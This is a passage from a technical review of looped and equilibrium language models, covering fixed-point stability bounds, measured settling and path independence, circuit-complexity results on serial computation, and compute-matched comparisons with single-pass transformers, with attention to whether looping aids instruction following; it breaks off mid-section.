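Contraction compares two states under the same prompt, whereas a paraphrase changes the prompt. Let x and x′ be the encodings of "reply in French" and "your answer must be in French", and let z*(x) and z*(x′) be the fixed points they lead to. Suppose that switching prompts changes the result of a single pass by at most Lx |x − x′|. Both states are fixed points, so the distance between them is

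|z*(x) − z*(x′)| = |f(z*(x), x) − f(z*(x′), x′)|

Changing the state first and the prompt second splits this into two parts:

|z*(x) − z*(x′)| ≤ Lz |z*(x) − z*(x′)| + Lx |x − x′|

Subtracting the Lz term from both sides and dividing by 1 − Lz gives the bound:

|z*(x) − z*(x′)| ≤ Lx / (1 − Lz) · |x − x′|

With Lx = 1 and Lz = 0.5, a difference in the encoded prompt can at most double on its way to the final state. With Lz = 0.9, it can grow up to tenfold. Both loops have exactly one fixed point per prompt and reach it from any start, but the limit on how far a change of wording can move that point is five times as high in the second. The one-number loop f = 0.9z + x reaches the tenfold limit, since prompts of 3 and 3.1 lead to fixed points of 30 and 31. A small change enters at every pass and the effects add up, which is also the source of the factor (I − J)⁻¹ in training.

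Making the factor as small as possible would not solve the problem. "Always name the company" and "never name the company" differ by one word, but the assistant has to treat them as opposites. Its response should change when the meaning of an instruction changes, but not when only the wording does. Lx and Lz do not separate these two cases. A model has to learn the difference in training, whether or not it loops.

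The bound also doesn't show whether looped models are steadier than single-pass models, which have sensitivity limits of their own. It applies to the model's states rather than to the tokens users see. A tiny shift in the state can change the answer if two tokens are almost tied, while a large shift may change nothing if one token is far ahead. Real paraphrases also often differ in length, and when they do, their encodings cannot simply be subtracted.

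### How often language models settle

Olszowiec and colleagues measured settling in the same eight looped models that they tested with noise. They counted a token as settled if the state's average step size in the last third of the loop was less than a quarter of that in the first third. They also counted how often the most likely next token changed from one pass to the next. The ranges below cover mathematics problems, arithmetic, and a mix of harmful and harmless requests.

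| Model | Prompt enters | Passes run | Tokens that settled | Changes of top prediction per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro-1.4B | once | 6 | 10–19% | 0.40–0.57 |
| Ouro-1.4B-Thinking | once | 6 | 40–62% | 0.36–0.65 |
| Ouro-2.6B | once | 6 | 93–96% | 0.26–0.39 |
| Ouro-2.6B-Thinking | once | 6 | 86–92% | 0.24–0.43 |
| LoopUS | once | 20 | 100% | 0.72–0.82 |
| Parcae | every pass | 8 | 100% | 0.26–0.35 |
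| Huginn | every pass | 16 | 98–99% | 1.35–1.72 |
| Rec-OLMo | every pass | 16 | 100% | 0.15–0.35 |

All three re-read loops settle on nearly every token, but so do two of the carry loops, LoopUS and Ouro-2.6B. Within the Ouro family, size matters more than any other factor in the table.

Whether a model's state settles is only loosely related to whether its prediction stays the same. Huginn and Rec-OLMo both ran 16 passes, and their states settled for at least 98% of tokens, yet Huginn changed its top prediction several times as often as Rec-OLMo. A state can also keep changing without changing the top prediction. Ouro-1.4B's state rarely settled, but on most prompt sets its top prediction stayed the same after the first pass for more than 80% of answer tokens.

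The settling test is also weaker than the mathematical definition because it only checks that the steps are shrinking. Steps of size 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on would satisfy the test over 16 passes, with a ratio of about 0.17, but a state that kept moving this way in a straight line would never converge. For Ouro, which took five steps between its six passes, the test compares one late step with one early step.

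This helps explain why Huang and colleagues treat Ouro as a model whose states do not approach fixed points, despite the high figure for its larger version. They note that Huginn's accuracy on school mathematics barely changes when every pass reuses the keys and values from the final pass, while Ouro's collapses. Ouro's earlier states are evidently too different from its final one to be interchangeable with it.

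### Path independence and correctness

A loop can settle every time and still end in a state that depends on where it started. The loop z → tanh(2z) settles near 0.96 from any positive start and near −0.96 from any negative one. Anil, Pokle and colleagues (2022), in *Path Independent Equilibrium Models Can Better Exploit Test-Time Computation*, called a model path independent if it ends in the same behavior from every start. To measure this, they ran a model on several inputs, then ran it again on each input, starting from the final state it had reached on a different one. The score is the average cosine similarity between the two final states for each input, where 1 means they point in the same direction.

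On mazes slightly larger than those in training, one network scored only 0.32 but solved 87% from its usual starting state. When the researchers searched for starting states that would mislead the network, it solved none. A network that scored 1.00 solved every maze from both kinds of starting state.

Anil and colleagues then tested whether path independence mattered by retraining 12 networks to compute prefix sums on bit strings. Starting half of the training examples from random noise made the networks more path independent and more accurate, including on strings longer than those in training. Adding a penalty that pushed different starts toward different end states lowered both. The networks also tended to be right on the individual strings where their end states agreed, so checking for agreement could help flag wrong answers without an answer key.

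A network can be path independent without reaching a fixed point. One maze-solving network ended in a repeating cycle of states. Using a different solver led to a different cycle, but the network solved more than 99.9% of mazes with either solver.

In looped language models, path independence is at best approximate. In Olszowiec and colleagues' noise test, the re-read loops gave equally good answers in different words. The models always picked the most likely token, so the text would have been identical if every start had led to exactly the same state. A small remaining difference can change one word, which then affects the choice of every later word.

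The strong link between path independence and accuracy comes from tasks involving mazes and bit strings, where training on correct solutions can teach a network a procedure that works at any size. In general, a loop can converge reliably on a wrong answer. If the right answer to a prompt x were 3x, the loop f = 0.5z + x would settle on 2x every time.

Movahedi and colleagues' model can settle without reaching a correct answer. It stops when its state has almost stopped changing. It solved 94.2% of a set of very hard sudokus, 87.0% of hard mazes and, with two attempts allowed, 6.2% of the tasks in ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract visual reasoning. Some failures may come from runs that hit another stopping rule before settling. But the researchers also compared two versions of the model on sudoku. The typical change per pass was similarly small in both, yet one kept gaining accuracy for almost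 twice as much computation as the other, so a nearly still state did not show that the model had finished improving its answer.

### Equilibrium language models

Recent work has reduced the computation equilibrium models need and made them better at predicting text. *Reversible Deep Equilibrium Models* (McCallum, Arora and Foster, 2025) describes a model that keeps two copies of its state and updates each from the other in turn. These updates can be reversed exactly, so training can recover earlier states instead of storing them and compute exact gradients for the passes the model ran. On a standard set of Wikipedia articles, a version with 94 million parameters reached a perplexity of 23.4 with 8 evaluations of its layer. The original equilibrium model needed 30 evaluations to reach 24.0, and an 18-layer single-pass model with 110 million parameters reached 24.1.

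Lin, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Deep Equilibrium Models*, trained a second network to jump from any point along a solver's path directly to the end, which made inference up to 20 times faster. "Consistency" here means that jumps from different points on one path should reach the same endpoint. Each path belongs to a single prompt, so the method does not train for consistent answers to different wordings of the same request.

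Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad trained larger language models than these, with up to 770 million parameters. In their attractor model, an ordinary transformer proposes an output state, and a smaller module then refines it until it converges. In a 60-million-parameter test model, 99.7% of tokens converged when the module received the proposal at every step, compared with 12.4% when the module received it only at the start. The 770-million-parameter model had a perplexity of 12.09, compared with 13.08 for a single-pass model of the same size and 12.49 for Parcae.

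After training, however, these models hardly needed the solver. They performed best with one refinement step, and the largest did about as well with none. Training had taught the ordinary layers to propose a state close to the fixed point. Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad count this as a benefit, since it saves computation. But it means that whatever stability such a model has in use comes mostly from a single pass through layers that the loop helped to train. (They also reported 91.4% on the hard sudokus, where Movahedi and colleagues' attempt to reproduce the result reached 71.4%. That dispute concerns small puzzle models, not the language models.)

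These studies measured prediction error, benchmark accuracy and puzzle-solving. They did not test whether a model that converges more fully is more consistent across prompts.

### Stable answers without a fixed point

A model's answers can stay the same over many passes even though its state never stops changing. Viakhirev, Borodin and colleagues (2026) examined what lets a model run for more passes than it did in training in *Agreement Rather Than Normalisation Keeps Depth Reusable in Looped Language Models*. They use "agreement" to mean a match between the loop used in training and the loop used later, not agreement between answers.

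Ouro normalizes its state after every pass, rescaling it to a standard size. The researchers removed this step between passes but kept it before the output, so the model's behavior with a single pass was unchanged. They then tested both versions on small logic circuits with yes-or-no answers, where guessing would score 50%. The unmodified Ouro-2.6B scored 64.2% at four passes, the number it was trained with, and still scored 58.3% at 32. Without normalization between passes, it scored 5.8% at three passes and zero from four onward. Scores this far below chance mean the model had stopped giving either of the two permitted answers. The size of its state had at most doubled, so runaway growth was not the cause.

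A loop does not need normalization between passes. Viakhirev and colleagues trained small models from scratch on the same task, with 16 random seeds for each design. At four passes, the number used in training, models without the normalization averaged 99.9% and models with it 96.3%. At 32 passes, the averages were 93.2% and 58.4%. So Ouro broke because its later layers had learned to use normalized states. In the models without normalization, the state grew almost fivefold in size over the passes while the answers stayed largely correct. The researchers suggest that each pass changes a larger state by a smaller proportion, so the loop settles in relative terms, but they did not measure this.

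Stability also depends on how many passes the gradient flows through during training. Huang and colleagues trained small models to run exactly five passes, then ran them for 64. The extra passes raised perplexity by more than 25% when the loss had been backpropagated through all five passes, but by at most 2% when it had been backpropagated through only the last two. Developers can therefore make a looped model much less sensitive to the number of passes. This is one part of answer stability, separate from sensitivity to wording.

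### Agreement across paraphrases

Ordinary language models are sensitive to wording. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) reports that when researchers rephrase questions in natural ways, average accuracy stays fairly steady but the answers to individual questions change considerably. Models often answer a question correctly in one wording and incorrectly in another. Having a model paraphrase the question and combine the results narrowed the gap without changing the model's architecture.

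Measuring how rewording affects responses to open-ended requests requires a baseline, because a model that samples its words at random gives different answers even to an identical prompt. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected 20 responses from each of 42 models to every prompt in a set of 30 requests, each worded five ways. Similarity in meaning averaged 0.821 between responses to the same wording and 0.781 between responses to different wordings, so rewording reduced similarity by only 0.04 beyond the effect of random sampling. This score doesn't measure whether responses follow instructions, however, since a French reply and its English translation could score as similar even if only one is in the requested language.

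No one appears to have published a comparable test of a looped or equilibrium model, so the claim that settled states make answers more consistent across wordings remains untested. Researchers could test this directly by giving the same instructions in several wordings to a model with an adjustable number of passes, then measuring the share of instructions it follows in every wording. If settling helps, that share should rise as further passes bring the state closer to its fixed point, and by more than the model's average adherence.

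## What more serial steps allow a model to compute

Looping also gives a model more serial steps, which are steps that each depend on the result of the one before. Suppose the customer-service assistant must reply in the language of whoever handles the customer's ticket, and the prompt lists forwarding rules saying that Anna's tickets go to Ben, Ben's go to Chloe, and so on. The model can't use Ben's rule until it has worked out that Anna's tickets go to Ben, so with a long list it could run out of layers before reaching the last name.

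Theorists have proved much about which tasks need more serial steps as the input grows, and their results are strong evidence that looping can help with long chains like this one. But ordinary instructions seldom involve long chains, so these results matter less for following instructions than for reasoning.

### What a fixed number of layers can compute

A transformer layer processes all tokens in parallel. A model with 40 layers therefore performs 40 rounds of parallel computation before each new token, whether the prompt has ten tokens or a million. Theorists describe the limits of such a model by comparing it to a circuit, a network of simple gates that operate on bits.

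TC⁰ is the class of problems that circuits can solve when, as the input gets longer, the number of gate layers stays constant and the number of gates grows at most polynomially. Each gate computes AND, OR, NOT or a threshold function, which outputs 1 if at least a certain number of its inputs are 1.

Attention consists mostly of weighted sums, and threshold gates can add and compare long lists of numbers in a few layers. A transformer of fixed depth can therefore compute only what TC⁰ circuits can, assuming the number of bits it uses for each value grows at most in proportion to log n. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) shows how precision affects transformers with padding, blank tokens that give the model extra room to compute. With enough padding, these transformers can solve exactly the problems in TC⁰ if precision grows with the input, but only those in a smaller class,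 AC⁰, if precision stays constant. AC⁰ circuits have no threshold gates and can't tell whether a long string contains an odd number of ones.

TC⁰ still includes counting, sorting, adding and multiplying, but it seems to exclude tracking five cups as someone repeatedly rearranges them. This task is complete for NC¹, the class of problems that circuits can solve when each gate has at most two inputs and the circuit's depth grows with log n. "Complete" means that if TC⁰ circuits could track the cups, they could solve every problem in NC¹, and the two classes would be the same. Most theorists believe the classes differ, but no one has proved it, so the claim that fixed-depth transformers cannot track the cups through sequences of every length depends on that assumption.

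Another such task is deciding whether a path leads from one point to another in a network of one-way links. This case assumes that TC⁰ differs from NL, which contains NC¹. This is a weaker assumption than TC⁰ differing from NC¹, because it follows from that assumption and could still hold if TC⁰ and NC¹ were equal.

### Letting depth grow with the input

Both tasks become possible if the number of passes grows slowly with the length of the input. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, proved that one looped transformer can track the cups through a sequence of any length n with

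8 × ⌈log₂ n⌉ + 9

layer applications, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. Eight layers repeat, nine run once at the end, and the weights do not depend on n. The result covers every regular language, meaning every pattern that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can check by reading the input once.

The model saves steps by combining neighboring rearrangements. Two rearrangements in a row amount to a single one, so the model can merge the first with the second, the third with the fourth, and so on, all at the same time. Eight rearrangements become four, then two, then one, which takes three rounds instead of eight. Combining 1,024 rearrangements takes ten rounds.

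*Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues, 2025) proves that a single layer is enough if it runs ⌈log₂ n⌉ times. But the layer has to be wide. For five cups, which can stand in 120 orders, its feed-forward network needs slightly more than 120², or 14,400, hidden units, about one for each pair of rearrangements it might have to combine.

Merrill and Sabharwal's construction for finding paths uses a similar shortcut. Each pass doubles the length of the paths that the model has checked, so a network of n points takes ⌈log₂ n⌉ passes. But the construction also needs n³ blank padding tokens, or about 2.1 million for 128 points, so the proof shows what is possible but doesn't describe what a practical model would do. More generally, *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025) shows that padded transformers whose number of passes grows as (log n)ᵈ can solve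 exactly the problems in TCᵈ, the class of problems solvable by threshold circuits whose depth grows at the same rate.

Some problems probably remain out of reach if the number of passes grows only as a power of log n. Unless the complexity classes NC and P are equal, a model with that many passes cannot always work out everything that follows from a set of if-then rules. Real instructions can resemble this problem, as when a company gives its assistant a long list of policies in which the conclusion of one rule triggers another.

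These theorems do not put the released looped models in a higher complexity class than single-pass ones, because each model always runs the same number of passes, either two or three, and so has a fixed depth. Inkling 2 Mini, with 48 layer applications, and GLM-5.4, with 106, are still limited to TC⁰ when they produce a single token.

Nor is a single-pass model helpless, because real inputs have a limited length. If every layer can have its own weights, 4 × ⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5 layers suffice to track the cups. By that formula, 32 layers can handle 64 rearrangements and 80 layers can handle 262,144. (Merrill and Sabharwal give somewhat higher figures, 107 and 440,000, because they do not round the logarithm up.)

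They also tested whether training finds such solutions. They trained ordinary single-pass transformers on 100 million sequences of up to 1,024 rearrangements, each drawn from a set of 60, and recorded how far into a sequence the best model of each size stayed at least 95% accurate. Doubling that distance took about 4.8 more layers, while doubling the width of a six-layer model added only about seven rearrangements. The fitted trends give about 310 rearrangements for a model with 24 layers, but only about 30 for a six-layer model twice as wide. If repeating a layer helped as much as adding a new one, 24 extra layer applications would let a model track a sequence 32 times as long.

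### Five lookups, pass by pass

For example, under the forwarding rules, Anna's tickets go to Ben, Ben's to Chloe, Chloe's to David, David's to Emma, and Emma's to Farid, who keeps his own. Finding out who handles Anna's tickets takes five lookups.

Suppose that each pass lets every position in the text do one lookup. The model could follow the chain from Anna, one person per pass, or it could keep a table of where everyone's tickets go and update every entry in parallel. On the first pass, each entry records one forwarding step. On each later pass, the model replaces each entry with the entry of the person it names, which doubles the number of steps it covers.

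| After pass | Following the chain from Anna | Table entry for Anna | For Ben | For Chloe | For David | For Emma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ben | Ben | Chloe | David | Emma | Farid |
| 2 | Chloe | Chloe | David | Emma | Farid | Farid |
| 3 | David | Emma | Farid | Farid | Farid | Farid |
| 4 | Emma | Farid | Farid | Farid | Farid | Farid |
| 5 | Farid | Farid | Farid | Farid | Farid | Farid |

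The table gives the answer after four passes instead of five, and a thousand lookups would take 11 passes instead of a thousand. But the faster method requires every entry to read every other entry, and a language model normally lets a token attend only to earlier tokens. The model would so need extra tokens after the list to hold the table, which is one reason padding appears so often in the proofs.

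A single-pass model with 40 layers could also do five lookups in sequence, using one or more layers for each. But it would have to learn the same skill several times, because the weights that look up Anna's rule in layer 10 are not available in layer 20. A looped model can learn the skill once and use it on every pass, an advantage that comparing depth alone leaves out.

The small models that Liang and colleagues trained on chains of relations learned something much closer to following the chain than to doubling. In their re-read loop, the position where the answer would appear held the current entity, and the model's attention moved along the list by one relation per pass. When the researchers replaced the state at that position with one from another prompt, the model took the entity from the other prompt and applied the next relation from the original prompt. In a similar test on their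 carry loop, they swapped one intermediate state in each of 64 problems of 14 steps, and in 73.4% of the problems the final answer changed to the one that would follow from the swapped state. The models were therefore using the intermediate results to produce their answers. On some other tasks, however, the models learned shortcuts that gave correct answers without representing every step.

### Replacing written steps with passes

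Chain of thought also gives a model more serial steps. Once the model has written "Anna's tickets go to Ben", it starts again at the first layer with that result in its input. A model that reasons in writing can therefore do far more serial work than a single pass through its layers allows.

Saunshi and colleagues proved that for any single-pass transformer that writes m steps of reasoning, always choosing the most likely token, some looped transformer gives the same output after m passes without writing out the steps. The looped model receives the same prompt followed by m dummy tokens, one for each written step. On each pass, it computes the next step at the next dummy position, converts the result into the form it would have as an input token, and makes it available to the following position. A counter in the hidden state tracks the number of passes so that each pass leaves the prompt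 and earlier steps unchanged.

Le and colleagues point out that more passes alone do not explain this result, since the looped model also needs the m extra positions, a wider hidden state, more attention heads and a few more layers. They suggest varying the number of passes and the number of extra positions separately, on tasks that require a known number of steps, to measure how much each contributes. The theorem also requires as many passes as written steps, so replacing a thousand tokens of reasoning would take a thousand passes, far more than the two or three that released models run.

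A few looped passes can compute more than the same number of written steps. Merrill and Sabharwal show that a fixed-depth model that writes a number of steps proportional to log n is still limited to TC⁰, while the same number of passes is enough to track the cups. A written step adds one token to the text, whereas a pass updates the state at every position, as in the table of forwarding rules. Chain of thought has the advantage when it can use many steps. *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* describes it as more powerful than padding and looping, under standard assumptions, but slower because the model must write its steps one after another. In that comparison, the number of passes grows only as a power of log n.

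Loops should therefore matter most when a model has to answer immediately or work something out between one written token and the next. An assistant that first writes out who handles the ticket needs them much less.

### What trained models do with more passes

Saunshi and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on three artificial tasks. The first was adding as many as 32 three-digit numbers. In the second, the model had to find the previous occurrence of a letter in a string, move to the letter after it, and repeat this 32 times. The third was solving arithmetic problems, written in symbols instead of words, in which some quantities depend on others.

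| Task | One layer, run once | One layer, looped | Separate layers, same depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding 32 numbers | 0.0% | 99.6% (12 passes) | 100.0% (12 layers) |
| 32 hops through a string | 49.0% | 99.5% (6 passes) | 99.6% (6 layers) |
| Chained arithmetic | 24.5% | 73.2% (8 passes) | 73.2% (8 layers) |

Performance on these tasks depends heavily on depth and hardly at all on whether each layer has its own weights. Single-pass models did just as well as looped models of the same depth. Models can also learn to solve a task in fewer steps than it has hops, since six layers or passes were enough for 32 hops.

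Equilibrium models iterate until their state settles, so they can take more steps on longer inputs without anyone choosing the number. *Implicit Language Models are RNNs* (Schöne, Rahmani et al., 2025) compared ordinary and equilibrium versions of Mamba2, a model that carries a running summary of the text from token to token instead of using attention. Both versions had to track rearrangements of five objects. The ordinary version needed at least 16 layers to handle sequences of 32 rearrangements and failed on longer ones. The equilibrium version, also trained on sequences of 32, could handle up to 128 by iterating more.

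The same team suspected that most words in ordinary text are easy to process and only a few need serial computation. To imitate this, they trained equilibrium models on sequences of 256 steps in which 10% were hard, then tested them on sequences in which half were hard. The models learned the task when allowed eight iterations during training, although they could run for longer in the test. No ordinary Mamba2 model in this experiment did better than chance. So a model can learn a serial procedure from data that only occasionally require it, at least when the training data contain only this task.

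*The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu, 2026) explains why looping a transformer's layers does not allow unlimited state tracking. When a new token updates a tracked state, the model needs the old state as input, so the new state must appear at least one layer higher. The state therefore climbs with every update until it reaches the last layer. More passes delay this limit but do not remove it. The equilibrium models of Schöne and colleagues can avoid this limit during generation because they pass each token's settled state to the next token, as an older recurrent neural network would.

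The most relevant evidence from a large language model comes from the research version of Inkling 2 Mini, which has an adjustable number of passes. Thinking Machines reports that the model's score on a serial reasoning benchmark kept rising up to ten passes, twice as many as in training. Its scores also rose on two tests that require using a long prompt. In GraphWalks, the model gets a list of the connections in a network and must find which points can be reached from a given start, a task close to the path-finding problem in the theorems. In MRCR, it must pick out the right item from many similar ones in a long conversation. More passes did not help on four tests of knowledge. These results are what one would expect if loops add serial steps but no stored facts.

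Zhao and Tang (2026), in *Towards One-Loop Inference for Looped Language Models*, tested the same research model on chains of three lookups, where it answered 124 of 128 questions correctly with three passes. They then ran only the first pass and used a small trained predictor to estimate the state after the second. Reading the answer directly from the estimated state gave 77 correct answers, while running the last pass from that state gave 115. The model evidently needs the last pass to compute many of its answers. But the predictor replaced most of what the middle pass contributed, so a model that uses three passes does not necessarily need to run all three.

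The benefit was much smaller on school mathematics. The model had to answer 144 multiple-choice questions without written reasoning, and it scored 47.2% with one pass, 45.8% with two and 48.6% with three, a difference of two questions between one pass and three. These problems also take several steps, so a model that has learned to chain simple lookups does not automatically use extra passes well on other multi-step tasks.

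### From serial steps to obeying instructions

To conclude from all this that looped models should follow instructions better, one needs five premises:

1. Some constraints take several serial steps to check.
2. Single-pass models do not have enough serial steps for them.
3. Loops supply the missing steps.
4. Training teaches the model to use those steps for checking constraints.
5. The failures that users see today come from a lack of serial steps.

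Some constraints take several serial steps. "Reply in the language of whoever handles Anna's tickets" takes five lookups to find Farid and another to find his language. But the three constraints in the original example need few serial steps. To write in French, the model has to retrieve one fact from the prompt. To check that a reply has three sentences, it has to count sentence endings, which TC⁰ circuits can do for texts of any length. To avoid the company's name, it has to compare the word it is about to write with the forbidden one. Deciding what to fit into three sentences is harder than counting them and may take more steps, but no one seems to have measured how many.

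A task needs more serial steps when its constraints depend on one another, for example when the permitted length depends on the customer's plan, the plan depends on the country, and the country depends on the order number. A model can check twenty independent constraints in parallel within the same layers, so adding constraints like these calls for more attention heads or wider layers instead of more passes.

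Whether a single-pass model has enough steps depends on the length of the chain relative to the model's depth. Large models have dozens of layers, far more than the number of dependent lookups in most real instructions, and they can also write out intermediate results. The theorems show that no fixed depth can handle certain tasks at every length, but they don't show that models fail at the lengths that occur in practice. A more realistic shortage would arise if a model learned to do lookups in only a few of its layers. It could then run out of useful layers after two or three lookups, and a loop would help by running those layers again.

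Loops give a model more serial steps, though released models add a fixed number. The theorems don't show whether training makes use of the extra steps. Mozer and colleagues stress that the proof about log-depth transformers shows that a solution can be constructed, not that a model can learn it. Models did learn to solve rearrangements and chained lookups, but researchers trained them on exactly those tasks and scored every answer. Training on ordinary text puts less pressure on a model to learn to check a reply against a chain of conditions. The GraphWalks result is evidence that some of the skill emerges in a general language model anyway.

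The weakest premise is that today's failures come from a lack of serial steps. Mozer and colleagues give an example from Gemini 3, an earlier Google model. A user asked it to think of a number and to answer guesses only with "higher", "lower" or "you got it". In its written reasoning, the model chose 42, but when the user guessed 42, it answered "lower". Mozer and colleagues treat this as a failure to track state. However, the number was in the model's input, so the model only had to retrieve it and compare it with the guess, which should not require many more layers. A shortage of steps also doesn't easily explain the MOSAIC results. Some models obeyed the same kind of constraint more or less often depending on its place in the list, even though its place does not change how many steps it takes to check.

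Another of their examples is more favorable to looping. In the prompt, Fred took the day off, got out his fishing pole and drove to the bank. The language model Gemma 2 9B resolved "bank" to mean a river bank, but only in its later layers. When it processed the following words, its early layers still received the ambiguous version, so those words could not make full use of the resolved meaning. The model could then go on to treat the bank as a place with a cash machine. A loop might help because the early layers would run again with the resolved meaning available. The ban on the company's name could fail in the same way if the model linked a nickname to the company only in its last layers. Mozer and colleagues did not test whether looping fixes such errors, but a second pass could improve adherence even to a simple constraint in this way.

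Researchers could separate these possibilities by giving the same instruction with chains of inference of different lengths. One prompt would ask for a reply in French, another in Farid's language, and a third in the language of whoever handles Anna's tickets. If a lack of serial steps causes failures, adherence should fall as the chain gets longer, and more passes should bring it back up while making little difference to the plain request for French. If more passes also improved adherence to the plain request, that would mean loops help in some other way.

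### Puzzle solvers and rules stored in weights

Small looped networks that only solve puzzles are among the most striking successes of repetition. Solving a sudoku, like following detailed instructions, means satisfying many constraints at once, but these networks may not settle whether looping makes language models follow instructions more reliably. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model, which Guan Wang and colleagues introduced in 2025, has 27 million parameters and two looped parts, one of which updates several times for each update of the other. Later that year, Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's Tiny Recursive Model replaced the two parts with a single network of about 7 million parameters.

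The Tiny Recursive Model learns to improve its unfinished answers. As Le and colleagues describe it, training on a puzzle is split into several segments, each with multiple passes. At the end of a segment, the training procedure scores the current answer and adjusts the weights. The next segment starts from the state the previous one ended in. The gradient flows only through the last complete round of passes, which saves memory. In Zhao and Tang's tests, the model solved 86.6% of a set of hard mazes with 16 passes.

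The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC-AGI tests, examined the Hierarchical Reasoning Model in August 2025. When an ordinary transformer of similar size replaced the model's two-part design, it scored nearly as well. The outer loop, in which the model repeatedly refines its predicted answer, mattered much more, especially during training. This supports the case for repetition, but not for the model's hierarchy.

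A person taking an ARC-AGI test infers a rule from a few example grids and applies it to a new grid. According to the same analysis, the Hierarchical Reasoning Model instead received the new grid and an identification number for the task. It had already trained on that task's examples, so it could use the number to select the rule it had learned. Much of its performance came from training on the tasks in the evaluation, and training on other tasks added little.

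Sudoku solvers store their rules in the weights as well. The network learns from solved puzzles that a digit may appear only once in each row, column and box, and at test time it receives only the digits already on the grid. In the notation of the repeated update f(z, x), the rules are part of f and the clues are in x. To solve a variant in which the diagonals must also contain different digits, the network would need new training, because its input has no place for a new rule. A language model receives an instruction such as "never name the company" as part of x. It has to work out what the instruction requires and apply it to a text for which the rule may never have mattered before.

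The difference is not absolute, because the clues in a sudoku are also constraints that the network receives as input and must respect. But these clues always have the same form, and training teaches the network what to do with them. Puzzle solvers show that repeated passes can satisfy many interacting constraints at once after a network has learned them. Results are much lower when the rule changes from task to task. In *Scaling to Tens of Thousands of Test-Time Iterations with Loop-Native Attention Residuals*, Liu (2026) reports that InfiLoop, a puzzle solver with 7 million parameters, solves 97.9% of very hard sudokus but only 13.6% of ARC-AGI-2 tasks with two attempts. ARC-AGI-2 is also difficult in other ways, so the changing rules may account for only part of that gap.

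In most of the lookup experiments, too, the model stores the rules in its weights. Liang and colleagues' models received a list of relations in the prompt, but had learned during training where each relation leads. GraphWalks is closer to instruction following, since the prompt contains both the network of connections and the request. But the request always calls for the same kind of search, which a model can learn as a fixed procedure, while a company's instructions to its assistant can be different every time.

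## Comparing looped and single-pass models fairly

Whether a looped model beats a single-pass model depends on which single-pass model it is compared with. A model that runs 12 layers twice could be compared with one that runs 12 layers once or with one that has 24 distinct layers. The looped model usually predicts text better than the 12-layer model and worse than the 24-layer one. A claim that looping improves instruction following therefore means little unless the researchers state what they held equal.

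### What "equal" can mean

A looped model with as many parameters as a single-pass model needs about the same memory for its weights but uses more computation per token. If it does better, the extra computation may be the whole reason. If the two models instead have equal effective depth and equally wide layers, they use the same computation per token, but the looped model has fewer weights. When training tokens are equal, both models are trained on the same amount of text, even if one uses more computation per token. To keep training computation equal instead, developers have to train a model with more passes on less text, as in one set of experiments in *Parcae* (2026).

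The compute each model uses is easy to estimate. A standard transformer layer of width d has about 12d² weights, so a layer of width 2,048 has about 50 million. Each time the layer runs, it performs about two operations per weight, a multiplication and an addition.

| | 12 layers, run once | 12 layers, run twice | 24 distinct layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer weights | 0.6 billion | 0.6 billion | 1.2 billion |
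| Operations per generated token | 1.2 billion | 2.4 billion | 2.4 billion |
| Sets of keys and values cached per token | 12 | 24 | 24 |

Running the block twice uses half the layer weights of 24 distinct layers but the same amount of computation. Training takes about three times as many operations per token as a forward pass, so the ratios between models stay the same. The estimate leaves out attention's comparisons between tokens, which also take equal computation in the two deeper models. A single-pass model could also match the 2.4 billion operations with 12 layers that are about 41% wider. So if the looped model beats the ordinary 12-layer model, the result doesn't show whether depth or just more computation made the difference.

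Reducing the memory needed for weights matters a lot on a laptop but less on a busy server. *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?* gives estimates for a 20-layer model with 1.1 billion parameters on an 80-gigabyte chip. Replacing most of the layers with two that run eight times cuts the memory for weights from 2.55 to 0.98 gigabytes. But this raises the number of 4,000-token conversations the chip can serve at once only from 105 to 108, because the caches take up most of the memory. Keeping all the layers and looping most of them eight times reduces that number to 16.

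Headline comparisons often match only parameter counts. Ouro-2.6B beats an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on several reasoning tests, but its four passes use roughly 10 billion weights per token, counting repeats. Zhu and colleagues also trained it on different text, with many worked solutions near the end of training, and on 7.7 trillion tokens compared with Qwen3's 36 trillion. The comparison shows that a small looped model can be very good, but not how much of its quality comes from the loop.

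### Twelve layers run twice

Saunshi and colleagues trained all three models in the table above, along with other looped layouts, on the same 250 billion tokens. They also trained a 24-layer model with a penalty that pushed its layers toward repeating the same weights every four layers. The scores are percentages except for perplexity, where lower is better.

| Model | Perplexity | Closed-book questions | Open-book questions | Math word problems | Reasoning primitives |
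|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 layers, run once | 8.16 | 8.2 | 26.9 | 26.7 | 35.7 |
| 12 layers, run twice | 7.90 | 9.3 | 30.8 | 34.3 | 51.2 |
| 12 layers, middle 4 run four times | 7.81 | 11.0 | 32.3 | 28.3 | 56.5 |
| 24 distinct layers | 7.40 | 11.2 | 33.9 | 29.3 | 47.5 |
| 24 similar layers | 7.38 | 12.5 | 36.2 | 36.4 | 57.2 |

A model that ran 12 layers twice scored 34.3% on math word problems, while a model with 24 distinct layers scored 29.3%. Both used the same amount of computation, but the looped model had half the layer weights. The looped model was worse at predicting text, with a higher perplexity (7.90 against 7.40).

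The math advantage is inconsistent across looped layouts. Of the five with the same effective depth, only one clearly beat the model with 24 distinct layers, and the other four scored between 24.8% and 29.8%. The advantage on reasoning primitives is more consistent, since all five scored higher than that model. These primitives are small artificial tests, such as finding a variable's value in the prompt, which is similar to finding a rule in it.

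Open-book questions are also relevant to instruction following, because the information the model needs is in a passage in the prompt. On these questions, the second pass closed 56% of the gap between 12 and 24 layers, compared with 37% on closed-book questions, which test memory. The model with 24 distinct layers still did better on both.

*CHASE* (2026) reports a similar pattern for an ordinary transformer and Mamba-2. Looped models had lower perplexity than models with the same number of parameters, but higher perplexity than models using the same amount of computation. They remained competitive on other benchmarks.

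### What one more pass is worth

Schwethelm, Rueckert and Kaissis measured the value of a pass by training 116 models, each with an effective depth of 20. Apart from two layers at each end in the looped models, the depth came from 16 distinct layers, eight run twice, four run four times or two run eight times. The researchers then fitted one formula for the loss on unseen text:

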